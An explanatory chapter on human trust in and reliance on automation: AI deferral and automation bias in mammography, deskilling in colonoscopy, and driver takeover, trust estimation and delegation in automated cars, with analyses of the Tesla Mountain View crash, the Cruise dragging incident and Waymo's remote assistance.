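The worst of the three bandits was right only about 75% of the time, and a different one performed best on each of the study's three datasets. A clinic would have to choose one before knowing the results. The records also covered only 504 videos, so each growth appeared about 17 times. A bandit that could recognize a growth from details such as the AI's confidence might have learned the diagnosis rather than whom to trust.

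One weakness of calibration distance as a measure of trust is that it also reflects poor diagnosis. The distance grows when the doctor and the AI are both wrong, even though neither could have done better by relying on the other.

Henrique and Santos assumed that the reward arrives immediately. In screening, a biopsy may confirm a cancer within weeks, but a missed cancer may not appear for two years. A bandit that counted every cleared scan as correct in the meantime would learn to favor whichever reader cleared the most. Henrique and Santos did not test with live users and left that to later work.

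### Readers who lean on the score

A second reader protects patients best when she makes her own judgment. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed how easily a machine's suggestion can replace a radiologist's own judgment. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and told them that an AI had suggested a category for each. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

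MASAI's radiologists saw the scores while they worked, so its results already include any such automation bias, and detection still rose. But detection can rise on average even if the bias causes some cancers to be missed. If the software gives a cancer a low score and the only reader looks less carefully because of it, there is no second reader to disagree. Hiding the score until the radiologist has recorded a first verdict would reduce this risk, but it would take more time and remove some of the guidance that may have helped in the trial.

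Deferral also changes which scans radiologists see. Suppose that 6 of 1,000 scans show cancer and the machine correctly clears 600 normal ones alone. The remaining 400 scans include all 6 cancers, a rate of 15 per 1,000. Radiologists might stay more alert when cancers are more common, but difficult scans are also more tiring to read than the same number of mixed ones. Kaza and colleagues would miss this extra fatigue because they measure workload by the number of cases, regardless of difficulty.

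### Loss of skill

People may also lose skills they stop using. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centers that had started using AI to spot polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

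Before the centers introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterward, the rate was 22.4% in 648 unaided examinations. The researchers suggested that doctors who got used to AI had become less attentive without it.

The drop is large enough to worry about, but the study was observational and can't establish the cause. The patients may have differed between the two periods, although the researchers adjusted for some differences. The centers were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so haste or fatigue could explain some of the decline. Three months is too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary habit of waiting for the machine's prompt.

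Mammography readers might be affected differently. MASAI's radiologists still read every scan in one of the two piles, so they kept practicing, though usually with a score in view. If CoDoC deferred to a single reader, people would read only about 15% of the scans. A clinic could have its radiologists read a random sample without software each month, which would give them practice and help reveal any decline in skill. It would need to include enough known cancers in the sample to measure a decline, because 1,000 ordinary scans contain only about five.

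## Automated driving: when the car drives and when the person must

A radiologist can take an extra minute over a difficult scan, but a driver may have only a few seconds to take the wheel back from a car that is steering itself. Engineers describe the division of work in such cars with six levels published by SAE International, an engineering society. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens graded each stage of a task separately, whereas an SAE level covers the whole driving task:

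| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback when the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person and system share them | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, on any road a person could drive | System | System |

Systems at Levels 3 and 4 work only in conditions that their makers specify, such as certain highways in good weather. The levels describe how driving is divided between the car and the person, not how well the car drives, so a poor Level 4 car could crash more often than a good Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

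### Why the middle levels are hard

At Level 2, the driver has to watch a car that rarely needs correcting. If it needs correcting once every 5,000 miles, for example, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will correct it two or three times a year and otherwise watch it drive properly, much like the Patriot crews waiting for a brief emergency. Calibrated trust doesn't solve the problem of staying attentive, because a driver who judges the car's reliability correctly will still expect no error in the next minute.

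Level 3 is the first level at which the system does the whole driving task and the person may do something else (*Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, 2021). But the person must take over when the system issues a request. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues studied such takeovers with 20 people in a driving simulator (*Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*). Drivers took over about 2 seconds after an alert of imminent danger and about 17 seconds after an alert that came in stages. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 60 meters in 2 seconds and 510 meters in 17 seconds.

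Drivers may take 17 seconds without needing that long, since people with more warning may finish what they are doing first. Two seconds may still be too short, because a driver can grab the wheel before she understands the traffic around her.

A driver's activity before taking over also matters. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), a study on real roads, drivers with nothing else to do kept their eyes on the road, while those writing on a phone became absorbed in the task. Drivers trusted the system less and paid less attention to the side task when the road was more challenging, which is a hopeful sign of what Lee and See called specificity.

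### Estimating a driver's trust from behavior

A car that can detect overtrust could warn the driver before she needs to take over. Hebert Azevedo-Sa and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed a way to estimate a driver's trust during a drive without asking her.

Eighty people, with an average age of 25, used a simulated Level 3 car. The car kept its lane and speed but couldn't steer around stopped vehicles, so an alarm signaled the driver to take over. While the car drove, participants earned points by finding the letter Q among Os on another screen. They lost five points whenever they failed to respond and the emergency brake came on.

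Each participant made two drives, each with 12 alarms or obstacles. For one group, every alarm was correct. The other groups had four errors per drive: four false alarms, four missed obstacles, or two of each. After each event, participants rated how much their trust had changed, and after each drive they filled in a trust questionnaire.

The researchers fitted a state-space model, which has one equation for how a hidden quantity changes and others for how it affects what can be observed. Here the hidden quantity is trust, on a scale from 0 to 100:

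trust after the event = 0.981 × trust before + effect of the event + noise

The effect on trust is +3.36 for a correct alarm, −0.61 for a false alarm and −1.30 for a missed obstacle. A driver whose trust is 70 moves to about 72.0, 68.1 or 67.4, respectively.

The other equations predict three behaviors from trust. When trust is 70, they predict that the driver will look at the side task 48% of the time, use the automation 64% of the time, and score 0.31 points per second.

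A Kalman filter combines the two kinds of equation. After each event, it works as follows:

1. It predicts the new level of trust from the old estimate and the event.
2. It predicts the driver's gaze, use of the automation and score from that level.
3. It compares these predictions with what the driver did.
4. It adjusts the estimate, giving more weight to the less noisy measurements.

Suppose the driver looks at the side task 68% of the time instead of the expected 48%, and the other measurements match the predictions. With the published parameters, the trust estimate rises by about 4 points once the filter has settled. Since the filter cannot separate trust from habit or enjoyment of the game, a driver who always looks at the side task that much for those other reasons causes errors that accumulate until the estimate is about 12 points too high.

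The researchers fitted the model to 76 participants and tested it on the other four, one from each group. The typical error was below 10 points for one person and below 20 for the other three. These errors are large compared with the changes the filter was meant to follow, because a single event could change the calculated trust score by at most 6 points. The researchers had calculated each person's trust during the drive by working backward from the final questionnaire, counting each step on the five-point change rating as 3 points.

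One of the four participants reported less trust after a false alarm, but she then looked at the road less, used the automation more and scored higher, so the filter's estimate of her trust went up. The filter might still be useful for a warning system, since her behavior may predict a late takeover better than her reported trust does. But four people is a very small sample, and the test would be more convincing if it compared the filter with a simple guess of average trust.

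The model also fails over longer drives. If every alarm is correct, the trust estimate for a driver who starts at 70 will pass the maximum of 100 at the 18th alarm. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledged that the parameters could change with experience and should adapt to each driver. Later research on such estimates includes *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), which applies its method to Level 3 driving.

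### Messages that raise or lower trust

An estimate of the driver's trust becomes useful when the car compares it with its own reliability. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2020) proposed a system that encourages drivers who trust the car too little and warns those who trust it too much. The messages raised trust in the first group, lowered it in the second, and shortened the average period of miscalibration by about 40%.

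This result concerns trust, and to show a safety benefit researchers would have to count late takeovers and collisions. The car must also estimate its own reliability accurately, which is hardest when it has failed to detect something. If a camera misses a stopped truck, nothing triggers a warning to the driver.

Information can also raise trust that is already high enough. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers who received information about the driving situation trusted the car more than those who didn't. Higher trust helps a driver who undertrusts the car, but it could make a driver who already trusts the car enough slower to take over.

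### Choosing a route with trust in mind

A car's choice of route can also influence trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* applies a trust-POMDP to a simulated town with 12 intersections. On each road, the car may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck.

The planner uses a model like the table-clearing robot's to predict when the driver will take over, with trust again scored from 1 to 7. The researchers based this model on an earlier online study with 100 people.

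The planner searches for the route most likely to meet a list of requirements, rather than adding up rewards. The car must visit three intersections in order, the driver's trust must never fall below 2, and at the end there must be at least a 50% chance that it is 6 or higher.

In a driving simulator, 21 people rode along both these routes and the shortest ones. The trust-aware routes met the requirements 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes, and average trust was 4.60 compared with 4.39. The paper's counts for the two trust-aware trips, 18 and 17 out of 21, come to 83% rather than 85%. With about 40 drives of each kind, the difference between the trust-aware and shortest routes is roughly three drives.

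The requirements also treat high trust as the goal, regardless of what the car can do. Because trust in this model grows when the car handles an incident well, the planner may favor a road with a pedestrian on it over an empty one. Participants suggested that the car could earn trust more simply by braking earlier for pedestrians. This would probably also make the car safer.

### A manager that assigns the driving

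The methods described so far let the person decide whether to take over. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, gave that decision to a separate software manager, which chooses at every moment whether the human or the machine should drive.

The manager's state consists of two images, representing what each driver can detect, along with facts such as the weather, the light and the distance to the goal. It has two actions: give control to the human or give it to the machine. The manager is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, from a single reward at the end of each trip:

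reward = 100 for reaching the goal, or −100 for failing − number of time steps − number of sudden reversals

In a sudden reversal, control passes from one driver to the other and straight back in three consecutive steps. The manager loses no points for an ordinary switch, and so could change drivers every few seconds without a penalty. The penalty for a sudden reversal is only one point, the same as for one extra time step.

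The reward could also teach the manager to prefer an early crash on longer trips. Reaching the goal is worth 200 points more than crashing, but a crash in step 20 scores −120, while a safe trip of 230 steps scores −130. This may not have mattered in the simulation, where normal trips were shorter (about 165 steps at one type of intersection).

Fuchs and colleagues tested the manager at simulated intersections. Fog, darkness or a blocked view could impair the human driver, and a blocked sensor or an inability to detect cars of a certain color could impair the machine. The manager avoided a collision whenever at least one of the drivers could. Compared with a manager that chose at random, it eliminated up to 26 avoidable collisions. It also raised the average reward by up to 127% in one setting and 390% in another, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the rewards were negative.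 Random choice is also a weak baseline, and a rule that chose the driver based on the weather report would have been a harder test.

*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) presents a manager that intervenes only when the car goes too fast, gets too close to another vehicle or crashes. The manager then chooses a driver, possibly the current one, who keeps control until the next violation. The penalty grows with the frequency and seriousness of violations. In some cases, the team performed up to about 187% as well as the better driver alone. Another version, in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024), also learns to limit changes of control that result from undesirable behavior.

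### What a real driver would add

All these delegation experiments used computer programs as the human drivers. The 2023 study assumed that both drivers were always paying attention and ready to take control, but giving the machine control lets a real driver's attention wander.

With the later manager, this problem would arise at a dangerous moment, because it steps in when another vehicle is closer than 10 meters. The simulated car covers that distance in about one second at top speed, but drivers in Schwarz and colleagues' study took about two seconds to respond to an urgent alert.

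A handover can be a mistake even when the person is the better driver. Suppose, using invented rates, that in fog the machine causes two crashes per 100,000 minutes and an attentive person causes one, but handovers add five crashes per 100,000 handovers. Switching to the person is worthwhile only if the fog lasts more than five minutes. A manager trained on simulated people who are always ready would switch as soon as the fog appeared.

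A real driver may also refuse to take over, or grab the wheel when the manager has assigned the driving to the machine. If the manager has always prompted her to take over in time, she may learn to stop watching for hazards herself, and the manager's learned model of her behavior will no longer be accurate.

### A fatal crash with partial automation

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X crashed into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2020. They show how four parts of the arrangement failed together:

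| Who or what | Intended role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Keep the car in its lane at a safe speed | Steered into the area between the highway and an exit, then accelerated to 71 miles per hour |
| Driver | Watch the road and correct the car | Did not brake or steer, probably because he was playing a game on his phone |
| Driver monitoring | Detect inattention and warn the driver | Measured force on the steering wheel; gave its last warning about 15 minutes before the crash |
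| Highway agency | Keep a working crash cushion in front of the barrier | Had not repaired the cushion after a crash 11 days earlier |

The car began to steer out of its lane almost six seconds before the impact, so an attentive driver could probably have corrected it. The NTSB blamed Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system, and found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed. Force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone.

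The driver had told his family that Autopilot had steered toward the same barrier before. He had the specific knowledge that calibration is supposed to provide, yet he wasn't watching when he reached that spot again, so overtrust alone doesn't explain what happened. He may have forgotten, or expected a software update to have fixed the fault.

Other Autopilot crashes involved similar inattention. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, published a review of Autopilot crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The review covered only crashes, so it can't show how often attentive drivers prevented them.

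### The Cruise accident

Removing the driver also removes the person who would notice when something unusual happens. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

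Pulling over is usually sensible, because a stopped car can block traffic and emergency vehicles. But suppose we rate the harm of blocking a lane at 1 and the harm of dragging a person at 10,000. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. A human driver would probably have known that she had just hit someone and got out to look. Remote staff could not realistically have stopped the car in the few seconds it was moving.

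Cruise also failed in its own role, because its staff did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

Firefighters, who had to free the woman from under the car, had been complaining about their role for months. By August 2023 the San Francisco fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year in which robotaxis got in its way. Firefighters weren't trained to operate the cars, but they had to deal with them when one stopped with nobody inside to move it.

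After the accident, Cruise changed its software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. People must then decide what happens next, which works only if someone can quickly find out what happened and tell the responders what the car will do.

### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help when the software can't resolve a situation. At Waymo, the largest US operator, the car sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and a person answers it or suggests a path. The software defers only that judgment. It continues to drive and can reject the suggestion. This avoids the danger of a person driving remotely over a delayed video link, but the car must first recognize that it needs help. The Cruise car's software instead misjudged the crash and acted on its mistake.

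The number of remote assistants a fleet needs depends on how often its cars need help. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then the head of Cruise, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The company had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each of 20 cars needs help 3% of the time, the chance that two or more need it at once is 12%. If ten assistants share 200 cars, the chance that more than ten cars need help at once falls to about 4%.

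This calculation assumes that each car needs help independently of the others, which isn't always true. On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. So many requests arrived together that some cars waited too long and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day can be inadequate during an emergency, when blocked streets do the most harm.

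### Supervised cars, eyes-off cars and robotaxis

Supervised driving is much more common than the other two arrangements. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive on city streets, but the driver remains responsible, so it is a Level 2 system despite its name. General Motors and Ford sell systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks where they are looking. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

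Eyes-off driving (Level 3) has made much less progress. Mercedes-Benz sold a system for certain highways in Germany, California and Nevada, but decided in January 2026 to leave it out of the updated S-Class after low demand. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, limited to certain roads and to speeds of 50 and 80 kilometers per hour. General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off driving in 2028.

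Robotaxis have grown faster. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026.

Waymo reported that in 127 million miles of driving through September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its choice of comparison could not easily explain so large a difference. The data are weaker evidence about deaths, because US drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles and would be expected to have only one or two over that distance.

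### Watch the driver, inform the driver or do without one

The Mountain View crash supports the case for better monitoring, because a camera aimed at the driver's face might have detected the distraction in time. Many carmakers have since added such cameras, but a camera alone is not enough. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 11 out of 14 partial automation systems poor. Monitoring also can't detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

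Better-calibrated trust would help drivers most when they decide whether to switch the system on. Once it is on, they still have to stay alert, and knowing about the fault didn't help the Mountain View driver do that. The manufacturer could instead block the system on unsuitable roads, as the NTSB has recommended. This requires no estimate of the driver's trust and protects people who never read the manual.

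Around 2013, Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, let employees use a highway driving system that they were supposed to supervise. Cameras recorded them putting on makeup and using their phones, and one fell asleep. The project then gave up on handing control back to the driver and concentrated on cars that needed no driver.

For robotaxis, that decision looks right so far. It is harder to apply to private cars, whose owners expect to drive anywhere and don't have a company's remote staff on call. For those cars, the case for face cameras and limits on where the system works is stronger than the case for trust estimation, which researchers have not yet shown to prevent crashes. Supervised systems also need to be compared with ordinary driving. Studies published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and an affiliate in 2024 found little evidence that partial automation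 prevented crashes, whereas simpler features such as automatic emergency braking do prevent them. A driver with automatic braking as a backup still steers and stays involved in the task, while the system brakes only when needed.
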